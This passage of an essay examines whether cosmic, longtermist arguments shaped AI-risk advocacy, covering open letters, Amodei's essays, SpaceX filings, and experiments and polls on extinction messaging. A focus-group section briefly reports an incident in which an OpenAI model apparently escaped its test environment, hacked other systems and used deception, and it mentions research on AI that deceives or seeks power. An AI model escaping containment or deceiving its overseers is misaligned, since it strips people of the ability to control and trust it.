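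| October 2025 | A conditional ban on superintelligence | Extinction | No | No |

Two of the three claims in the cosmic case, the size of the future and the lack of signals from other civilizations, are missing from all four appeals. The third, the succession of humans by machines, does appear, but as a threat. The pause letter asks whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark had asked readers to imagine being proud of such heirs.

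The simplest explanation for why open letters leave out the cosmic argument is that they need signatures, and every extra premise gives somebody a reason to refuse. Suppose four in five potential signatories would accept each of three premises: that unborn people count, that ships can cross between stars, and that computers can have minds. If those opinions are independent, only about half would accept all three. The Center for AI Safety explained in a preamble that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to make known how many experts share that concern. A short text with few premises suits that purpose, whatever its drafters think of the cosmic argument.

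### Tegmark and Aguirre as campaigners

Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and is its executive director, are both cosmologists, but their recent campaigning contains very little cosmology. In the institute's press release for the 2025 statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Tegmark appealed to public opinion, saying that experts want a ban and that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the poll the institute released with the statement. Five per cent of those polled supported unregulated development, but the other 95 per cent could include people with no opinion, and 64 per cent opposed building superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

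Aguirre objected in the same release that companies are racing towards AI "designed to replace people", against the wishes of the public, scientists and religious leaders. According to the institute, his study *Control Inversion* argues that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". The obvious audience for that argument is governments and companies that hope to win the race, since it appeals to their own interests and doesn't depend on concern for future generations. In March 2026 the institute also published a Pro-Human AI Declaration. Its summary presents a choice between machines that replace people in ever more roles and trustworthy AI that protects dignity, liberty and communities.

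The breadth of the 2025 coalition is one plausible reason for this restraint. Its members include the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Such people can unite to defend humanity as it is, but probably not around a debate about which post-human successors would deserve the galaxy. Tegmark has spent enough time on that question to know how much people disagree about it. But nothing in the release shows that he left the question out for that reason.

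### Amodei's two essays

Amodei, who trained in physics and worked in biology before co-founding Anthropic, has explained in writing why he avoids cosmic language, though he has also used it.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei gave four reasons why he and his company had said so little about the benefits of AI. One was to avoid "sci-fi" baggage. He thought the small community that discusses radical futures often does so in a tone full of uploaded minds and space exploration, which makes others "take the claims less seriously". He objected to the tone's unstated assumptions about which futures are desirable, not to the possibility or likelihood of the technologies, and wrote that the result often reads like "a fantasy for a narrow subculture". He also disliked talk of AI leaders as prophets who guide their people to salvation.

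The essay mostly follows this advice. Amodei covers five subjects (physical health, mental health, poverty, governance and work) and considers only the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. Bostrom's estimate of 10^58 lives relies on the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Amodei cites the same minimum, along with the speed of light, as a reason very intelligent machines could not transform the world overnight.

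Amodei's essay still draws on science fiction. It closes with a novel by Iain M. Banks about the Culture, a fictional civilization that lives among the stars. Amodei uses the novel to argue that fairness, cooperation and autonomy tend to win in the long run, and he does not count the Culture's planets or people as part of what is at stake.

*The Adolescence of Technology* begins much closer to the cosmic case. Amodei published it on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). He opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer who has found an alien signal tells a panel that she would most like to ask the aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. Sagan had used that phrase in 1978, when nuclear weapons were the main worry. Amodei applies it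 to AI and wishes he had the aliens' answer. Near the end he imagines the same story on "thousands of worlds", where each species that survives industry and nuclear weapons faces its "hardest and final challenge" when it learns to make machines that think.

Yet in the same essay he criticizes some of the people who warned about AI in 2023 and 2024 for using "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction", which he thinks made a political backlash inevitable. Most of the essay is about the near future. He asks readers to imagine that they advise a government on national security, and that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appears around 2027. He worries that the country might turn hostile, help terrorists, serve a dictator or wreck the labour market, and that its inventions might have effects nobody foresaw. His remedies include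 export controls on chips, limited regulation and progressive taxes, and the case for them doesn't depend on anything beyond Earth.

The two essays conflict less than they seem to. In both, Amodei mainly objects to prophecies of salvation or doom, and a well-known film is a gentler introduction to the subject than an estimate of how many minds a galaxy could run. But by his own account, talk of space makes a writer less credible to most readers, and he accepted that risk in the first sentence of his longest warning. In a headline, Kahn recommended the essay "more for his remedies than his warnings", but this is one journalist's preference, and Kahn may have heard the warnings before.

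The passage about thousands of worlds works as a parable, but as an argument it would run into the difficulty that Grace and Hanson raised. Amodei thinks humanity's odds are good. If thousands of species in this galaxy had faced the same test with similar odds, a thousand or more should have come through it with powerful AI, and we would have to explain why astronomers see none of them. He avoids this problem because he says only that he can imagine such worlds and does not place them in the Milky Way. Calling the challenge "final" also repeats Bostrom's assumption, which Thorstad questioned, that civilization will be safe once it has passed this one danger.

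The metaphor of adolescence matters more for policy because it implies that the transition can't be avoided. Amodei calls the passage "inevitable" and thinks the creation of AI probably became so when people invented the transistor, or even when they learned to control fire. He considers it "fundamentally untenable" to stop the technology or slow it substantially. Instead he wants democracies to keep chips from autocracies for a few years and use the lead to build more carefully. Garrett started from a similar picture but called for strict global regulation. Several signatories of the 2025 statement reject inevitability outright, among them the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who called superintelligence "completely unnecessary". The disagreement depends on whether countries could verify and enforce an agreement to stop. Amodei argues separately that they could not, but a story about other worlds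 can't settle the question.

### The stars as a reason to build

Elon Musk has urged caution about AI in plain language, but has used cosmic language when raising money. In January 2015 he gave $10 million for research in support of that year's open letter. According to Stop Killer Robots, he gave as his reasons that "AI safety is important" and that he wanted to keep AI "beneficial for humanity". He also signed the pause letter, which Daily Maverick's *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023) reprinted with his name in the headline.

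In February 2026 Musk announced that his rocket company, SpaceX, had acquired his AI company, xAI. He wrote that the merged firm would be "scaling to make a sentient sun" and would extend "the light of consciousness to the stars". Fortune (2026) noted that he did not mention Grok, xAI's chatbot, which some countries had recently blocked because it produced sexualized deepfakes of women. Musk also made a business case in the announcement, complaining that AI now depends on large data centres on the ground (quoted in Capacity, a trade publication) and predicting that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years.

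The same language then appeared in SpaceX's May filing to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) quoted the filing's mission statement, which again ends with the light of consciousness and the stars. TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions* quotes the filing as saying that AI "accelerates SpaceX's mission". The cover of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the company's main industry under code 7370, which covers computer programming and data processing. The mission mattered to investors for a practical reason, because Musk's shares carry ten votes each and theirs carry one, so he would decide how much of their money to spend on it.

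*The Phrase Elon Musk Slipped Into SpaceX's IPO Documents* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the filing describes life confined to Earth as an existential risk with a probability of one, and sets the goal of becoming a Kardashev Type II civilization. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by how much energy they use, and a Type II civilization uses the whole output of its star. SpaceX's plan includes factories on the Moon and a network of AI satellites that would run on about a petawatt, or 10^15 watts. That is dozens of times the power humanity uses today, but still far short of Type II, since it is only roughly one part in 400 billion of the Sun's output of 4 × 10^26 watts.

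A probability of one is correct over a long enough period, because the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. But it can't be used to work out how soon anyone has to leave. If Ord is roughly right that most of this century's risk comes from dangers people create, and that AI is the largest of these, a company that speeds up AI to settle Mars could easily add more risk than it removes.

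Musk and Bostrom both think the future could be immense, that extinction would waste it, and that people now alive can affect the outcome. They disagree about whether AI is mainly a danger to that future or mainly a way to reach it. Bostrom's case for safety over speed rests on how long the stars will last, so anyone who cites the same stars as a reason to go faster needs a further premise, perhaps that some other disaster is close or that a more reckless rival would build advanced AI first. Either could be true, but supporting it would take evidence about conditions on Earth.

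SpaceX has also adjusted its confidence to its audience. In an earlier application to launch a million data-centre satellites, it called them "a first step toward becoming a Kardashev Type II civilization". Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* contrasts that claim with the more cautious share filing, in which, as Phillips also reports, the company admits that its plans rely on technologies that don't yet exist. Investors can sue over misleading statements, so a company has good reason to disclose its doubts to them, and the admission does not prove that Musk is insincere about his ambitions in space.

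The evidence about Altman is thinner. In *Altman On Dyson Spheres, Colonizing the ‘Light Cone’*, Amir Efrati of The Information cites one unnamed person who had heard Altman speak about superintelligence as a means to settle other planets and eventually other star systems. This person said Altman had even talked at OpenAI about colonizing the light cone, which is in effect the affectable universe. If the account is accurate, Altman, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, also regards the cosmic endowment as something for his company's technology to claim. The two positions are compatible, since someone who wants to colonize the light cone has a strong reason to fear extinction.

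### What moved founders and funders

The strongest claim for the framing's influence would be that it led people to found organizations or pay for research. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is an obvious person to examine, since he helped found both the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge centre. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), who ran the centre, records that Tallinn helped fund the conference behind the 2015 letter, but gives no reason for the gift. The two organizations' names suggest an interest in the long term, but don't show whether Tallinn was thinking about the far future of the cosmos or about his own family.

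Amodei has been more explicit about what influenced him. In 2024 he wrote that one of his main reasons for focusing on risks was that they are the only thing standing between humanity and "a fundamentally positive future", which he described as a world with less disease and poverty. In a footnote to the 2026 essay he recalls that an article by the computer scientist Bill Joy had "a profound impact" on him when he read it 25 years earlier. Joy warned that new technologies, including intelligent robots, endangered people on Earth, and he proposed giving up whole areas of research. Amodei admired the article but rejected the proposal. His recollection does not establish whether he would have acted differently if he had never read it.

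Stated motives are harder to interpret when money is involved. SpaceX's filing refers to both the light of consciousness and a potential market of $28.5 trillion, and a founder could sincerely want both. Efrati suggested that Altman's cosmic goals help explain his lack of interest in running all of OpenAI, but this is a reporter's inference from a second-hand account, and many chief executives delegate for more ordinary reasons. Private letters or grant memos written before a decision would be better evidence than essays written afterwards. A funder who changed plans soon after encountering the argument, and said so at the time, would be stronger evidence still.

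The reasons for omitting the argument are just as hard to determine. Amodei's remarks about science fiction show that one prominent author avoided the subject deliberately, but none of the four appeals explains why it omits space or the far future.

Signature counts can't show which wording works either. In February 2024 the Future of Life Institute and the Elders, a group of former political leaders, published a letter calling for "long-view leadership" on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. It has 2,672 signatures. The superintelligence statement had almost 65,000 soon after its release, according to the institute's newsletter, and later passed 134,000. The letter's appeal to the long term may not explain the gap, since the statement also came out after 20 more months of AI progress, dealt with a single danger and was signed by Prince Harry.

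## Experiments and polls on how the public responds

Psychologists, political scientists and campaigners have tested how people respond to descriptions of extinction, headlines about AI catastrophe and the word "longtermism". None of them set out to test a message about galaxies or alien civilizations, and the experiment that comes closest did not ask about AI, so the evidence on cosmic framing is indirect.

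### How bad people think extinction would be

Parfit thought a war that kills everyone would be far worse than one that kills 99 per cent, but he expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the smaller war. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, as part of a project with 2,507 participants. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations, and didn't specify what the catastrophe was. They also lowered the deaths in the middle outcome from 99 to 80 per cent to make recovery seem more plausible.

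Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Most ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. Only these participants answered the main question, which was whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dead, or between 80 and 100 per cent dead. Those who chose the second difference were counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Schubert and colleagues gave some participants only the outcomes. Two other groups read versions with less immediate harm to people. In one group's version the victims were zebras, and in the other's the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A fourth group read the original outcomes with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, including the long future humanity could have if anyone survived. A fifth read that, without extinction, humanity would recover if necessary and live for a very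 long time in a world "better than today in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or sadness.

| What participants read | British public | US public | Oxford students | People working to reduce existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare outcomes | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
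| Very long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The reminder roughly doubled the share of the public who found extinction uniquely bad, and the description of a wonderful future more than tripled it. These percentages leave out people who ranked the outcomes in some other order, but leaving them out doesn't explain the result. When everyone in the British groups is counted, the share is 19 per cent for the bare outcomes, 39 per cent with the reminder and 67 per cent with the wonderful future. The weakest result is for sterilization in the United States, where the difference from the bare outcomes could be due to chance.

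This is good evidence for part of the cosmic case. Many people don't think about the distant future when they judge a catastrophe, but they give it weight once someone mentions it. However, the most effective text asked participants to assume a happy future. Schubert and colleagues separately surveyed 183 Americans, who expected the future to be only about as good as the present. An advocate of the cosmic case has to persuade readers that a much better future is possible, and that ships can travel between stars, before the size of the loss can move them. The experiment mentioned neither space travel nor digital minds, and participants didn't have to judge whether the danger was real. It therefore couldn't test Amodei's main worry, that talk of space makes a writer less credible.

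Schubert and colleagues recruited the 71 people in the last column through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and social media groups about existential risk. They suggest that finding extinction uniquely bad may be a key reason people devote themselves to preventing it. But joining such groups could also lead people to this view, since members soon encounter Parfit's and Bostrom's arguments and may learn which answer is expected.

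### Whether higher stakes change priorities

People can think human extinction is uniquely bad and still want the government to spend its money on hospitals. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. In each sample, 66 to 70 per cent said extinction within a century would be bad. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to future generations and the pain of those who would die. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in China.

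When Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans about extinction by itself, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When they asked another 251 to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, ahead of only transport and car crashes. Both questions measure concern, but the ranking makes people choose between issues, which most polls about AI don't do.

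The median American thought extinction would need a 30 per cent chance of happening this century to deserve top priority. To see whether they could lower that threshold, Coleman and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,000 people. Half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million, which was meant to make the far larger scale of extinction more obvious. Their median threshold for extinction was 9.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. But when both groups weighed extinction against healthcare, education and three other issues on a scale from −3 to +3, their average scores were almost the same, at 0.64 and 0.54.

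In a further experiment with 568 people, some took a 10- to 15-minute course in expected value, the kind of reasoning Bostrom's case for reducing existential risk relies on. The course didn't lower their threshold or make extinction a higher priority, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 per cent.

These results suggest that bigger numbers may not persuade the public. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city in the experiment, and drawing attention to that difference did not change people's priorities. Comparing 10^14 with 10^58 future lives seems unlikely to do better, since both numbers are too large to picture. But Coleman and colleagues varied how people thought about the number of deaths and the arithmetic of risk, and did not describe the future that extinction would prevent. Describing that future changed people's judgements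 in the earlier study.

Their data also show how much wording can matter. The control groups in the two experiments averaged 0.54 and −0.68 on the same scale, although both came from the same recruitment website, two months apart. That gap is 12 times the difference the city question made. One possible reason is that only the first experiment's question about priorities spelled out that extinction meant "the entire human population being killed".

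### Whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms

Critics of existential warnings often argue that they draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ between groups in subject but not in tone.

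The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. "Capability" is how capable people thought AI was of causing the harm, "likelihood" is how likely they thought the harm was within ten years, and "impact" is how significant they thought it would be. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

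| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, present harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, present harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, present harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
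| Likelihood, present harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, present harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, present harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, present harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for present harms also rose, though mostly by amounts that could be chance. The seventh, perceived impact in the second experiment, fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, as critics would predict. The third experiment was larger and did not reproduce this result, and its margin of error makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Regardless of what they had read, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

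So a few alarming headlines don't seem to make individuals care less about deepfakes or bias. Governments and funders are a separate question, because a person can worry more about everything, but a committee that spends an afternoon on extinction has less time for discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, likewise treats the result as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulation an open question. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that talk about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

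### Which warnings people say would make them act

The strongest evidence against leading with extinction comes from a study by people who want governments to reduce that risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), by staff of the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. In each, they saw four random messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

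Of the six messages, the one about jobs scored highest, the one about children also did well, and the one about existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that campaigners should start with everyday harms and use the resulting pressure to win rules, such as safety testing and independent audits, that would also help against catastrophes.

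"Mobilization" here means a stated preference, since nobody had the chance to sign anything. The method also produces only relative scores, so one theme would have come first even if none of the 18 messages would have moved anyone. The focus groups gave a reason to doubt the winning theme. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own work as political, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

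Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. The messages were similar in length but used different tactics, such as stating a risk, appealing to a consensus or telling a story. One mental health message, in which someone says an AI therapist made them doubt what was real, did badly enough to pull down the average for its theme. Without it, people chose the mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. Existential risk might also have done better or worse with different messages, but it did poorly across so many groups that a complete reversal is unlikely.

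Trippenbach and colleagues suggested that extinction messages fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience of such a disaster, though they acknowledged that they hadn't tested these explanations. Avoidance of death fits the results poorly, since people in focus groups repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots, and messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk. Lack of personal experience fits better, and if it is the main obstacle, mentioning distant galaxies would probably make the messages less effective.

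Hearing about a real incident can make an AI catastrophe seem more plausible. The research firm Engagious played messages about AI to focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who recorded their reactions on dials. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception. Participants who heard it found catastrophic risks much more plausible, and many were horrified.

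They also began to mention *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The new script had acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood, which may have prompted these comparisons. They still took the danger seriously once they knew of a real case. Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, so this was not a controlled experiment. In the July groups, people supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who wants those policies may not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction or that humanity's future in space is at stake.

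### Longtermism, existential risk and other labels

In *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, Rethink Priorities compared the names and descriptions that effective altruists use for their work. In a sample of about 2,100 Americans, longtermism did poorly whether people saw the word, a description or both. The description called it a moral priority to influence a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", a much shorter timescale than Bostrom considers.

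About 1,200 British respondents rated how much they liked several topics on a seven-point scale. Longtermism averaged 4.75, compared with 6.00 for AI safety and 5.95 for reducing global catastrophic risk. A randomly chosen rating of AI safety would be higher than one of longtermism about 78 per cent of the time. Longtermism also came last when respondents said which topic they wanted to learn more about. But its score was above the midpoint of 4, so on average people mildly liked it.

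An earlier Rethink Priorities test, described in the EA Forum post *Long termism vs existential risk*, gave a different ranking. Educated members of the public reacted about equally well to longtermism and existential risk. As names for the danger, "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did better than "existential risk". "Global catastrophic risk" did well in both tests, so the evidence for using that phrase is stronger than the evidence for never mentioning the long term.

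Rethink Priorities also gave about 1,400 Americans either a moderate or a more controversial description of several causes. The controversial description of AI safety mentioned "the extinction of humanity". People generally liked the controversial descriptions less, but they were as positive about preventing pandemics that "could threaten the destruction of humanity" as about strengthening health systems, perhaps because they remembered Covid-19. The welfare of digital minds was among the least popular causes in either version, though many people were neutral. This is a problem for the cosmic case, because digital minds make up most of the lives in Bostrom's and Newberry's largest totals.

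Campaigners can't rely on intuition to predict such results. Rethink Priorities set up six prediction markets on its findings without revealing them, and the forecasters were right about only two. Their mistakes included expecting people to prefer effective altruism to global catastrophic risk reduction, and effective giving to AI safety.

Respondents to *The long term future an attitude survey* showed more support for the hope that humanity will spread to other solar systems than for a population of ten billion over one billion. If that pattern is general, people like the idea of exploring space more than the idea of adding people, whereas Bostrom, in *Astronomical Waste*, values settlement for the lives it makes possible. However, respondents had read two articles before they answered, and one commenter objected that this made their views less representative.

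### Public opinion in 2026

Polls show that worry about AI threatening human survival is now common in the United States. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on another September poll, in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

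People also see AI as more of a danger to society than to themselves. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 40 per cent considered generative AI very or extremely risky for society, while 23 per cent said the same about the risk to themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

These polls don't show that the cosmic argument caused the concern, and one trend suggests that it didn't. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share among conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. An argument that has been in print since 2003 can't easily explain a recent rise among liberals alone. News about AI and the politics of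 the companies that build it are more likely causes. The split could also make action harder, since *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) concludes that politicizing AI reduces its potential to mobilize people.

Widespread concern about AI does not mean that voters will act on it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60 per cent of respondents said they were concerned about losing control of AI. They also cite a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

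### The experiment that is missing

The main studies measured different things, which is why their results can all be right.

| Study | What people read or considered | What researchers measured | Random assignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schubert and colleagues | Extinction from any cause, with or without a long or happy future | Moral judgement | Yes |
| Coleman and colleagues | The number of deaths, or a lesson in expected value | Priorities | Yes |
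| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines about AI catastrophe, present harms or benefits | Ratings of each risk | Yes |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 18 short messages about AI | Which message people thought would move them | Each person compared random sets |
| Rethink Priorities | Names and descriptions of causes | Liking and interest | In part |
| Engagious | Scripts about AI risk | Focus-group reactions | No |

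A direct test of cosmic framing would assign people to read one of four articles about AI. The first, a control, would cover the technology without mentioning catastrophe. The second would argue that AI could kill everyone now alive. The third and fourth would repeat that argument with the same evidence and proposed policies. The third would add the loss of a million-year future on Earth, and the fourth would add both that loss and the loss of a future in which humanity settles the galaxies. Neutral material would keep all four the same length. Researchers would need several versions of each article so that the result would not depend on one badly written sentence.

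The most useful comparison would be between the last two articles. Schubert and colleagues give good reason to think that mentioning a long future makes extinction seem worse. Nobody can tell from their data whether mentioning galaxies adds to that effect or cancels it by making the writer seem less believable. Participants would therefore rate how bad extinction would be, how likely it is, and how far they trust the author. They would then divide real money between a charity that works on AI catastrophe, one that works on present harms from AI, and one that has nothing to do with AI. Because the money is limited, this would also test for distraction better than separate ratings do. Researchers would also count how many people used a link to write to a legislator.

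Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose that 10 per cent of those who read about a long future on Earth write to a legislator, and that mentioning the galaxies raises this to 12 per cent. Researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They should also contact participants again months later, after some have read further articles and replies from critics, because people in a real debate hear the other side.

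Even then, an average could hide the effect that matters most to a small movement. If the cosmic argument doesn't move most readers but leads one in 5,000 to found an organization or spend a career on AI safety, a group of 3,800 readers would have an almost even chance of including no such person, and one or two cases could easily be coincidence. Researchers would be more likely to detect the effect if they gave the articles to computer science students still choosing a career and followed them for several years.

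## Reviews, interviews and criticism from researchers and other writers

Nobody has run that experiment, but the reviews of *Life 3.0* are something like an informal version of it. Tegmark covers courts, weapons and jobs early in the book and the settlement of the universe later, so a reviewer could accept one half and balk at the other. AI researchers have also rated introductions to AI risk, and several critics have attacked the cosmic visions directly. Most of these critics object to a whole way of thinking, and few say whether a plainer warning would have persuaded them.

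### The reception of *Life 3.0*

Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, reviewed Tegmark's book for Nature in 2017 and wrote that he was "unlikely to disagree strongly" with its premise. He called Tegmark's suggestion that present decisions could let life flourish for billions or trillions of years "both seductive and overwhelming", which could be praise or a warning. Russell was also an ally of Tegmark's. According to Rose (2017), in *When Machines Run Amok*, he and his textbook co-author had endorsed a 23-point statement of AI principles that Tegmark helped to draw up that January.

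The historian Yuval Noah Harari reviewed Tegmark's book for the Guardian, in a piece that also ran in Gulf News as *We are ignoring the AI apocalypse*. He praised its account of the basic terms and debates, though he wanted more on how AI and biotechnology will combine. He thought Tegmark was "probably correct" to raise the discussion to a cosmic level, since non-organic life may one day spread through the galaxy, but he feared that many readers, perhaps most, would not follow. Political systems barely manage to plan for decades, he wrote, and voters in 2017 had Donald Trump and Brexit to deal with.

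Later experiments support half of that prediction about other people. Schubert and colleagues found that ordinary people give weight to a long future once someone mentions it, but in surveys by Coleman and colleagues, extinction still ranked below most everyday issues.

Other reviewers either didn't discuss the book's ideas about space settlement or liked them. In Undark's *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia* (2017), the journalist Dan Falk described robot judges and automated weapons as down-to-earth concerns and the second half of the book as more philosophical. He discussed machine goals and consciousness but not space settlement, and he found the book "significantly more grounded" than Tegmark's previous one, about multiple universes. Book Marks' *Life 3.0*, a collection of review extracts, includes one critic who rejected Tegmark's argument that humans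 are probably alone but liked the idea of intelligence from Earth spreading throughout the universe. Kirkus Reviews called the book "often wildly speculative", but its reviewer singled out Tegmark's answer to mass unemployment, a near-term subject, as a stretch.

Frank Rose, writing in the Wall Street Journal, thought the exercise seemed "divorced from reality" because Tegmark neither defended nor rejected most of his dozen scenarios. Rose still credited him with making the fear of runaway superintelligence more respectable. The achievements he listed were an institute, a conference and the statement of principles, and Tegmark could have accomplished all three without discussing humanity's future in space.

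The most hostile review was Leonardo Impett's *Prometheus Wired* in the New Left Review. Impett complained that the book has "rather more detail about the structure of the Milky Way" than about how machine learning works, and ignores the role of these systems in global capitalism. He mocked the chapter on Dyson spheres, black-hole power plants and laser sails as a string of "fancies". He saw the cosmology as a symptom of a movement led by physicists and wealthy industrialists, rather than one that grew out of the worries of engineers in AI laboratories.

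Impett's review is good evidence that the cosmic chapter can make a book somewhat less credible, at least to a reader on the political left who knows the technology. But he also doubted the claim about AI on separate grounds. Alan Turing showed that any universal computer can run the same computations as any other. Impett pointed out that this doesn't show that a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter, without touching anything. He would probably have reviewed the book unfavorably even without the cosmic chapter.

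Robin Hanson had the opposite reaction. He had been writing about the colonization of the universe since the 1990s, so the cosmic scale didn't put him off. In his review, *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, he questioned Tegmark's expectation that AI would first become clever in general and then pick up any particular skill from modest data. He argued that people don't learn that way, because students mostly acquire specific skills and are famously bad at transferring them, even from a lecture to a slightly different exam question.

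Falk reported that Science, Nature and quite a few newspapers had reviewed the book favourably, so the cosmic chapter did not prevent a good reception, though it may not have helped. Editors tend to give such a book to someone interested in the subject, and people who find the topic absurd seldom volunteer to read a 364-page book about it.

### What machine-learning researchers liked to read

In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Vael Gates, Collin Burns and colleagues tested introductory texts and talks on machine-learning researchers, the audience that advocates of AI safety most wanted to convince. They recruited 28, chosen at random from those who had published at three leading conferences in the field in 2021. The researchers rated each text or talk from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

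The researchers liked a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt best, followed by a talk by Gates and an essay by Sam Bowman, then pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. They tended not to like an essay by Ajeya Cotra, and they liked Joseph Carlsmith's work even less, though both were favourites among effective altruists. In their comments, they asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk, and wanted authors to be "realistic" and not "speculative".

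Cotra and Carlsmith were writing about AI systems that deceive people or seek power, not about space. If these researchers found that too speculative, they would presumably have found an estimate of 10^58 future lives even more so. But none of them read such an estimate, and a sample of 28 people is very small. If ratings of a text typically differed by 1.5 points between readers, its average would be uncertain by more than half a point either way.

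Readers of the results also noted that people can like a text without changing their minds. Only part of the last of Steinhardt's four posts discussed the dangers of AI, so his series may have won because readers had to accept so little. One commenter suspected that reputation explained the pattern, since a claim that sounds deep from a respected colleague may sound speculative from a stranger. The commenter suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped. Gates agreed that status probably mattered, but didn't have the money or time to run that test.

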